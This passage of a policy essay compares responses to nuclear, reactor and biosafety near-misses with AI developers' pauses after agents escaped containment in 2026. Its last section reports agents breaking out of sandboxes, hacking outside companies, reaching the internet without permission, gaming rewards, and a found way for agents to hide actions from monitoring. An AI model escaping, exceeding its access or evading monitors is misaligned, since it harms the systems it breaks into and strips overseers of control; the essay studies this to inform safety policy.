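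People still disagree about how close these incidents came to war. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June 1980 alarms had brought the United States close to war, because trained staff had recognised the error within minutes. They counted 147 conferences in 18 months to assess possible threats to North America. Only four led to a second conference with more senior officers, and none led to the final conference, which includes the president. This is reassuring evidence that people caught errors, but the tests were fairly easy. Sagan asks what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He concludes, in a passage that Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the military had less success than people knew at the time, but more than they "should have reasonably expected".

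The Soviet alarm had the least effect outside the organisation responsible. Petrov correctly judged it false because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Engineers had to rewrite the software that was supposed to filter out reflections. But the Soviet Union kept the incident secret for years, so nobody abroad could check for a similar fault or cite the incident as a reason for restraint.

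### A stuck valve in Ohio

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape. A misleading gauge made the operators think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes, they realised what had happened and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and suffered no serious damage.

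Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had supplied the reactor, understood the danger. Joseph Kelly, who had investigated the incident at Davis-Besse, suggested in November that the company warn other operators against turning off the pumps too early. In February 1978, his colleague Bert Dunn wrote that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Another department worried that Dunn's proposed instructions would cause different problems, and its questions went unanswered for months. James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had also been trying to interest his superiors in the incident, and finally got to see two commissioners on 22 March 1979.

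Six days later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor running at nearly full power. The operators again cut back the emergency pumps, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, so only a little radiation escaped.

The warnings failed because Babcock & Wilcox had no reliable way to turn an engineer's concern into advice for operators. Race pressure doesn't explain the failure, since sending customers a page of instructions would hardly have helped the company's competitors. An AI developer with no rivals could fail to pass on a warning for the same reason, so less competition wouldn't be enough to make people act on near-misses.

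### After Three Mile Island

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for new reactors for almost a year, and the owners of other Babcock & Wilcox reactors had to shut them down temporarily to make changes. The NRC then wrote new rules on training, emergency plans and control rooms. For example, a light at Three Mile Island had shown only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, so the NRC required instruments that showed whether such a valve had actually closed.

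In December 1979, the power companies founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends experienced staff from other power stations to inspect and confidentially grade each station. A poor grade can raise the owner's insurance premiums. The companies accepted this because an accident at the worst station could turn the public against all of them. Most also had a regional monopoly, so they lost little by showing one another their weaknesses. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the end of the 1990s, although the new rules and the operators' growing experience also contributed.

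AI developers also suffer when a competitor's accident frightens the public, so they have some reason to set up a similar body. But because they compete directly, they would be much more reluctant to let a rival's staff inspect their work.

Orders for American nuclear reactors were falling before the Three Mile Island accident, which often gets the blame for ending the industry's growth. Power companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew more slowly, while reactors became much more expensive to build and finance. The accident probably made it harder for orders to recover, because it raised costs further and strengthened opposition. But companies finished many of the reactors they had already started, and American nuclear output more than doubled between 1979 and 1990. Anyone who attributes an AI slowdown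 to a caught takeover attempt would likewise have to check whether investment was already falling.

Even without an arms race, governments reacted very differently to the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. Germany, which had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had passed a nuclear phase-out law in 2002, shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and the last three in 2023. Japan had shut all its reactors by May 2012 but had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. China stopped approving new reactors for about a year and a half, then resumed building on a very large scale.

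### Did near-misses lead to disarmament?

Germany could give up nuclear energy on its own because it could get electricity in other ways. A country that gave up its nuclear weapons during the Cold War would have had to trust a rival that kept them. This helps explain why near-misses led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a hotline and improve their alarms while they went on building missiles. They extended this kind of cooperation, which was safer for them than disarming, even when relations were poor. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a 1976 protocol on emergency messages that apparently stayed secret until 2013.

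An obvious objection is that the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to cut their arsenals. In 1987, President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, almost 2,700 in total. By 2020, the combined American and Russian stockpiles were 87% smaller than in 1986. If a near-miss had led to these cuts, rivalry would be less of an obstacle than the earlier record suggests.

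The most likely candidate is Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983 that practised the procedures for a nuclear attack. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since about 1981 and feared, among other things, that NATO would disguise its preparations as an exercise. Lewis and colleagues list several details that could have alarmed Soviet intelligence, including an earlier airlift of 19,000 American soldiers under radio silence. Reagan had planned to take part, but his advisers removed him because they worried about how Moscow would interpret his involvement.

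It isn't clear how frightened Soviet leaders were. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that they didn't see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. A secret review in 1990 found that the United States might inadvertently have put relations on a "hair trigger" (quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015). Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) suggest that senior officials feared a first strike to varying degrees. Jones thinks the evidence points to both real fear and bluster (*The 1983 War Scare*, 2013). Chatham House (2022) notes that people still debate whether several historical cases were close calls.

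The Able Archer scare probably strengthened Reagan's turn towards negotiation, which had several causes. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), which Lewis and colleagues cite, Beth Fischer argues that the scare helped bring about this change, and the timing fits. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to reassure them, and in January 1984 he gave a notably conciliatory speech. But he had already sent Brezhnev a personal appeal for better relations in 1981. In the weeks before the exercise, he had also watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that depressed him, and received a briefing on the American war plan. Some of the best intelligence about Soviet fears reached him only after the speech.

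Even then, Reagan couldn't reduce the arsenals by himself. The United States began deploying new missiles in Western Europe within two weeks of the exercise, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. Reaching an agreement took four more years and required a new Soviet leader, Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons. He also said the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had shown him what a nuclear war would mean. Most of the cuts came later, as the Cold War ended and the Soviet Union collapsed. Near-misses may have made some leaders more willing to disarm, but those leaders had to wait for the rivalry to ease.

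AI developers may not be able to wait that long. NORAD's better alarms reduced the risk of an accidental war even while the Soviet Union was adding thousands of warheads. But monitoring that catches one AI model might not catch a more capable successor. If a caught takeover attempt leads only to measures that make the race safer, those measures will have to improve at least as fast as the models do.

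## How biosafety near-misses were handled

Biologists have several times stopped a line of research because of a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone. Airlines and nuclear powers rarely stopped operations for that reason. Biosafety, which means preventing accidental infections and leaks from laboratories, is therefore the best precedent for people who hope that a caught takeover attempt would bring a pause.

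| Start of pause | What stopped | Who could enforce it | How long it lasted | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Two kinds of genetic engineering experiment | Nobody | Seven months | Safety rules that depended on the risk |
| January 2012 | Experiments on how H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals | Nobody | A year | In the United States, an extra review before funding |
| October 2014 | New federal money for making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | American funding agencies | Three years and two months | Review by an expert panel before funding |
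| May 2025 | Federal money for similar work on any pathogen | American funding agencies | Still in force in November 2026 | A funding ban, with review of borderline projects |

### Restraint before any accident

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment because colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

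In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, one kind used animal tumour viruses and the other made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. No recombinant organism had made anyone ill. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

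It helped that few laboratories could do this work. The letter's 11 signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the method, so they were asking for limits on their own research too. Most of the others who might have gone ahead depended on public grants, and colleagues who had observed the moratorium would review their next applications. The moratorium covered only a small part of their research, and nobody had a product to sell yet.

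In February 1975, about 150 scientists (134 according to Time) met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

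NIH began relaxing the guidelines in January 1979, after two and a half years, and had lifted most of the special restrictions by 1982, mainly because of new evidence. Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not realistically become a germ that causes epidemics. Researchers in a high-security laboratory then fed and injected mice with bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus, and the mice hardly ever became infected.

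Competition also played a part. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists beat a Harvard team in a race to make human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard team had taken its experiment to a British military laboratory because it needed more secure facilities than it had at home. Genentech's team used artificial DNA, which the rules largely didn't cover. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, some of which would have covered companies, but passed none after scientists lobbied against them.

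Relaxing the rules looks right in hindsight, since no known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA. But Asilomar is a better precedent for a short pause before an industry exists than for stopping an industry that already has customers.

### Sixty days that became a year

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations to watch for. Critics of this gain-of-function research feared that the new viruses could start one if they escaped.

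On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause so that governments and scientists could discuss the risks. They extended the pause and ended it only on 23 January 2013, when they judged that several countries had settled their rules. They asked those working in the United States or with American funding to keep waiting. The American rules came a month later and required an extra review before the government would fund such experiments.

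The pause covered only experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily, though Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* calls it a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research. Other work on the virus continued. An American advisory board first asked both groups to leave important details out of their papers, then changed its mind. Both papers appeared in full in 2012, before the pause ended, so anyone with the right training could read how to make the viruses.

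### Three accidents and an unrelated pause

In June 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned about 75 of its staff that they might have been exposed to live anthrax, because a laboratory had failed to kill the bacteria before passing them on. In July, the CDC admitted that it had also sent out a fairly harmless flu sample contaminated with H5N1 bird flu, and that its leaders had taken about six weeks to hear of it. That month, a scientist clearing out a cold room on the National Institutes of Health campus found vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus.

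Nobody fell ill. The CDC closed the two laboratories responsible for the anthrax and flu mistakes and temporarily stopped shipments from its most secure laboratories. The government's response also went beyond the CDC's own laboratories. On 17 October it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread among mammals through the air. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* cites the laboratory accidents as the reason for reassessing the risks.

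However, the journalist Talha Burki notes that none of the well-known accidents of 2014 involved gain-of-function work. They made the public doubt that even the best government laboratories were safe, and scientists who had opposed the ferret experiments for years used that doubt to press for a pause. The Thule crash had similarly ended the American airborne alert by helping people who already wanted to end it. A caught takeover attempt could likewise lead to a pause in a kind of AI work that wasn't involved in the attempt but already had well-organised critics.

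As written, the pause was broad. It covered any influenza virus, including the milder strains, according to the official questions and answers from HHS, the American health department. Researchers could still study viruses as they occur in nature, and agencies could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* reports that 21 studies lost their funding. NIH later made exceptions for ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS, so the pause lasted the full three years for about 11 projects.

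NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department published new rules for funding. The main requirement, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017), was that an independent panel assess the safety, benefits, risks and ethics of any work on an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic before the department would consider paying for it. The panel reviewed only a few projects in the years that followed. It approved new work at both laboratories that had made the ferret viruses, and the experiments resumed in 2019.

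Gain-of-function research on these viruses therefore slowed for several years. The pause ensured that someone outside the laboratory weighed the risks first, but it did not end the research.

### From a pause to a ban

COVID-19 made the argument far more heated, because some people believe the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. The government wrote a stricter policy in 2024, and universities prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

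The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready. In July 2025, Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards. At least 22 were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. An NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

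The order requiring the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave officials 120 days to write it, but they took 441. The policy bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen easier to spread or bringing back an extinct one. It covers every pathogen instead of a fixed list. If a project might produce one of these outcomes, a new independent body has to check that it doesn't fall under the ban.

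But the suspended projects couldn't restart straight away. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension ends once the review body exists and agencies have published their own guidance. The policy gives agencies 120 days for this in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline was either 17 November 2026 or mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still listed the projects as paused while NIH worked out its requirements.

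The pauses of 2012 and 2025 both lasted much longer than planned because they depended on rules that officials hadn't yet written. An AI pause would probably overrun for the same reason if training could restart only under new rules. Opponents of a pause may know this, which would make them more reluctant to accept such a condition.

Even some supporters of tighter control dislike the new policy. In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, warns that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. But Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy in *New USG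 policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, partly because it rules out experiments like the ones on ferrets.

Nate Soares used COVID-19 to argue that a warning shot wouldn't lead to coordination on AI. His argument is weaker now that the United States refuses to fund the most dangerous gain-of-function work. But that refusal came six years after the pandemic began and took a change of president, and it still isn't a worldwide ban.

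### Leaks that didn't stop the research

Other laboratory accidents led to repairs or to no changes. The SARS virus, which killed nearly 800 people in the 2003 epidemic, escaped from laboratories three times in the year after the epidemic ended. A student in Singapore caught it in September 2003 and a scientist in Taiwan caught it in December, but neither infected anyone else. In Beijing the following spring, two researchers fell ill and the infection spread to seven more people, one of whom died. Staff there had apparently worked with live virus that they thought they had killed. Health workers traced and isolated contacts before the outbreak could grow.

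Governments responded quickly. China closed the institute, punished senior officials and issued national regulations on laboratory safety before the end of 2004. Singapore passed a law on dangerous germs and toxins in 2005. Many near-misses lead to no binding rules. These did, but the rules only governed how laboratories handled SARS and other germs. No government called for a general halt to SARS research, probably because people wanted a vaccine in case the disease came back.

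The Soviet Union responded far worse to an anthrax leak in 1979. That April, spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. The death toll makes this a disaster, although it would probably have been much higher if the wind had blown towards the city centre. The laboratory belonged to a secret biological weapons programme that broke a treaty the Soviet Union had ratified in 1975. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security service took away hospital records. Some Western scientists found the story plausible. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

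Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that the Soviet leadership responded by moving anthrax production to a larger plant in Kazakhstan. If a state hid a caught AI takeover attempt and then expanded the work somewhere more remote, that would be close to the worst outcome. Soviet leaders could respond this way because they controlled the laboratory, the doctors and the press. A private AI company controls much less, but it can still keep an incident secret while the evidence stays on its own computers, as OpenAI's delay in reporting its agents' earlier escapes shows.

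### The funder's lever

In 2014 and 2025, the American government could stop research without passing a law because it was funding the research. Grants come with conditions, and an agency that wants to stop an experiment can refuse to renew its grant. NIH has used such conditions since the 1970s. Its recombinant DNA guidelines are still a "term and condition of award", according to its summary of the draft policy that would replace them (NIH, 2026).

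The conditions are powerful because they put much more than one project at risk. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that breaks the rules could lose its current federal funding and up to five years of new life sciences funding. Suppose a university receives $300 million a year in life sciences funding and wants to keep a forbidden project worth $2 million. A full five-year ban would cost it $1.5 billion, so its expected loss would exceed the project's value even if the chance of being caught and banned were one in 500. Each award will also make compliance a condition of payment, so an institution that lies about complying could face a fraud suit for triple damages.

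Federal funding conditions also cover some privately funded work. Universities that take federal money for life sciences must report dangerous gain-of-function research that someone else pays for. But the government only encourages companies without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and warns that refusing could count against them if they later seek grants or contracts. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. The 2025 order called for a plan for privately funded work within 180 days, but the 2026 policy still left a working group to explore the options.

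Frontier AI developers are mostly in the position of those companies. Their money comes from investors and customers, who could in principle attach conditions to it. For example, an investor could release the next payment only after outside experts had approved a model's training. But an investor in AI would lose money from every month of delay, whereas NIH lost no profit when it stopped paying for flu experiments. A leading AI company can also probably find another investor, while a virologist turned down by NIH has few other sources of funding.

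Governments could use their own contracts in the same way. This would work only on a developer that needed the contracts more than it needed to keep up with its rivals. The officials who bought the model might also be the least willing to see it withdrawn.

Computing power is probably the closest equivalent to a research grant. Frontier developers need more of it for each generation of models, they buy it from a small number of chipmakers and data centre owners, and they can't easily replace it. A government could require these suppliers to cut off a developer that broke the terms of a pause. However, the suppliers would lose sales, and a developer that already owned enough chips could continue for a while. NIH could act within weeks in 2025 because the conditions were already in its grants. Unless governments write similar conditions into chip sales and data centre contracts before an attempt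 is caught, they will have to negotiate them afterwards, when attention may already be fading.

Otherwise a pause has to rest on law or consent. Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed in 1976 that a law needn't take long. Its council halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of ordinary residents studied the question. In February 1977 it passed an ordinance that applied NIH's guidelines to everyone in the city, regardless of who funded the work. Biotechnology companies moved there anyway, partly because they knew what the rules were. But if a city or country tried this with AI, training runs would be easier to move elsewhere than laboratories.

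## What AI developers did after their agents broke out in 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 are the closest available test of how AI developers would respond to a caught takeover attempt. The developers knew that they had lost control of capable agents, and they had to decide how to respond while competing with one another. The test is imperfect because nobody has shown that the agents that broke into outside systems were seeking lasting power.

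OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted some of their work. These were the main interruptions to training and testing:

| What stopped | Trigger | How long | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models meant for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, starting in late July | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | The attack, and the hacking ability of its next model, Astra | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
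| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | An agent's escape on 20 September | 11 days | Evidence that the repair worked, and more attempts to break the system |
| Anthropic: hacking tests of unreleased models | Break-ins during tests run by outsiders | Running again by 31 August | Several layers of protection instead of one |
| Anthropic: RL in higher-risk environments | The same break-ins | Several weeks, and longer for some | A monitor that blocks escape attempts, and human review in some cases |
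| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks, from November to January | Higher standards of security and alignment |

### OpenAI's first stop

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI carried out an emergency shutdown of the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece to decide what could resume. It paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.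 OpenAI later acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research".

Besides the agents in the July attack, OpenAI had trouble containing another model, which it described that month. It had paused internal use of this model for a time. Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted code, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

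Tests of Astra raised a second worry in early August. They suggested that Astra, which had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's safety policy classes this ability as critical. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plan to delay Astra's release.

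OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. The largest planned RL run and much of the work with Astra were still on hold. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, told TIME that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", as Forkast reports.

The large run restarted on 28 August. If OpenAI had held it back since 20 July, the delay was 39 days. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the runs the company held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so the delay probably affected later models more than Astra itself. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

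OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't put a figure on either. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers, or about one extra chip for every five. This will keep slowing OpenAI's research slightly after the pause ends, unless the company stops monitoring or finds a method that needs less computing power.

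The company also changed what its staff should do when they are unsure whether an alert is real. In June, on-call staff had let a test continue despite clear warning signs. Staff who receive the most serious kind of alert now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are supposed to pause the activity if they can't. The same rule would help with a caught takeover attempt.

OpenAI tried to improve its models' behaviour as well as their containment. In simulated tests based on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model might behave better in a simulation it recognises, but the results show that the company did more than repair the specific weaknesses its agents had used.

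### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, 17 days after Astra's release, another OpenAI model reached the internet without permission. It was working on a search task in a closed environment when it found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through the service that looks up web addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, points out that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its security improvements, and concludes that those improvements weren't enough.

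OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally. Customers apparently kept their access to the models already on sale. The company promised not to restart until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tried again to break the system.

For those attempts, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research environments, and some succeeded. According to the company's statement, quoted in The Tribune, they found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Its developers had corrected the code in February without realising that the error was dangerous, and hadn't released a new version. OpenAI repaired what the agents found and restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The other accounts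 agree that the incident happened on 20 September, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, which would make the pause 29 days long.

Finding these flaws was useful, but it also shows how much the repairs after July had missed. Such a test can find only the escape routes that today's agents can discover. OpenAI restarted training to produce better models, and some of those may discover routes that the testers overlooked. OpenAI would then need to pause again or have monitoring good enough to catch the escape.

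The public learned of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had published a summary of an earlier review of OpenAI's monitoring. They had found a trick that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. They also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal activity of OpenAI's stronger agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

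OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups said they hadn't verified this. Their review ran from 21 July to 11 August and covered the monitoring system as it stood by 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Their statement is therefore not evidence for or against the September repair. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports the statement alongside the restart, which could make the groups seem to doubt that repair. OpenAI mainly supported the September repair with the results of its own tests.

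While training was still paused, OpenAI also halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates this to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had already paid to train the model and could have sold it almost immediately. Only 25 days earlier, the company had released a model that did very well in its alignment tests, so better behaviour in one model evidently did not guarantee it in the next.

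But OpenAI didn't abandon the whole series. Around 28 October, Willison (2026) was already writing about GPT-6.1 Terra, a model in the same series that is two sizes smaller than Astra in OpenAI's naming scheme.

### Anthropic's stops and its January delay

Anthropic started checking its own records because of what had happened at OpenAI. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, it began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. It found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, the first in April, and that nobody had noticed for about three months. This is good evidence that a public incident at one developer can make another look for the same problem. Google disclosed only in September, after a newspaper asked about it, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

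On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report that raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic initially said that no pause on its most capable models would be necessary as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI's announcement four days later as a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious.

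On 31 August, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also stopped RL in its higher-risk environments, which are collections of tasks, tools and scoring rules in which a model practises. Most RL was running again by the end of August, so the pause had probably begun by the time Anthropic said in its risk report that it didn't need one. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic meant a complete stop in the risk report, but anyone who read only that report would have thought that training was continuing as normal.

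Anthropic also looked for a cause by deliberately training a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a high score. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved less. Unlike a report about one badly configured test, this result gives every developer that uses RL a reason to check its own training environments.

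Several of the measures in the August post began before the break-ins became public. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training after noticing a model was gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. The same month, it started moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. These measures can't count as responses to the public scare that came later, but they show that a developer may slow some of its work without one.

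The longest delay came in the autumn, when Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Amodei announced the delay, of at least six weeks, on 30 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders, and it adopted the experimental 14-day wait before a new model can help with research.

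Amodei says that no incident, or credible worry about one, led to the delay. If so, the delay isn't a direct response to the break-ins, but they may still have contributed by changing what the company considered safe enough. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Moving senior staff away from building the next model is a sacrifice, though he doesn't estimate how large.

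Anthropic did all this after weakening its promise to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that the company had once committed to stop training powerful models if they outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled this back in February. Under the new policy, it no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. So by the summer, Anthropic was stopping some of its training voluntarily and could resume when it chose.

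### What kept going

By 2 September, only two leading developers had revealed a pause in training, and Anthropic was the second. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave for a better model. Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers released new models in August and September. Meta had reported in early August that one of its models had broken into another company during a test.

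Investors didn't lose interest either. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when they announced their pauses. Anthropic sold its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such offering on record. Eleven days later, it announced the delay to its next model. The sale suggests that several weeks of partial pauses and a series of embarrassing break-ins hadn't made it hard to raise money for more AI development. It doesn't prove that investors were indifferent to safety, since some may have thought that a careful company would last longer.

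Many employees wanted something firmer than separate decisions by each company. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, as one would expect from companies in a prisoner's dilemma, which would benefit from slowing down together but lose out by slowing down alone. The letter was also easy to support because nobody had yet agreed on the terms.

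OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon have abilities like those of its July agents. If OpenAI is right, a pause by one or two companies would give everyone a little more time but wouldn't prevent another escape elsewhere.

### Weeks against months

In the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October, OpenAI's two general pauses in RL training lasted a total of 25 days, about a third of the period. Its largest RL run may have been paused for as many as 50 days, if the second general pause stopped it too. Anthropic's delay will last at least 42 days.

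Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If that means three months, a 50-day stop would use up more than half of a company's lead over its nearest American rival, but only about a quarter of a six-month lead over China, the low end of his estimate. Neither company has yet accepted a delay that would let a Chinese developer overtake it, so their behaviour shows little about whether they would accept one if safety required it.

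The pauses could still have delayed the frontier by their full length if the company that paused was far enough ahead. If capability doubles every four months, a 25-day delay leaves it about 13% below trend and a 50-day delay about 25%. These are upper estimates, because other research continued and the companies could use the time to prepare better training runs. A 13% shortfall would be hard to detect in test results, while a 25% shortfall might be visible in OpenAI's next big model, though it would be hard to separate from the other reasons some models improve more than others.

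OpenAI released the first model that it treated as highly capable at hacking in February and the first at the critical level in September, seven months later. Its two general pauses together lasted about an eighth of that time. They were longer relative to the gap between individual versions, since OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. A two-week pause can therefore disrupt a release schedule without much affecting what models can do a year later.

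### Restraint or repair

Some of what the companies did is hard to explain if race pressure always keeps developers from slowing down. OpenAI announced its pause days after its closest rival had said no pause was necessary, and it withheld a finished model while preparing to sell shares. Anthropic postponed pretraining although it had no specific incident to answer for. If the only choices were to pause or race, a developer that saw little risk would have done none of this, but real companies can slow down for a few weeks without leaving the race.

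The developers may also have felt forced by their own staff. OpenAI had lost several senior people who worked on safety or ethics, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, staff influenced the decision roughly as supporters of a slowdown hope they would after a caught takeover attempt. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra are a clearer example, because the company halted its release.

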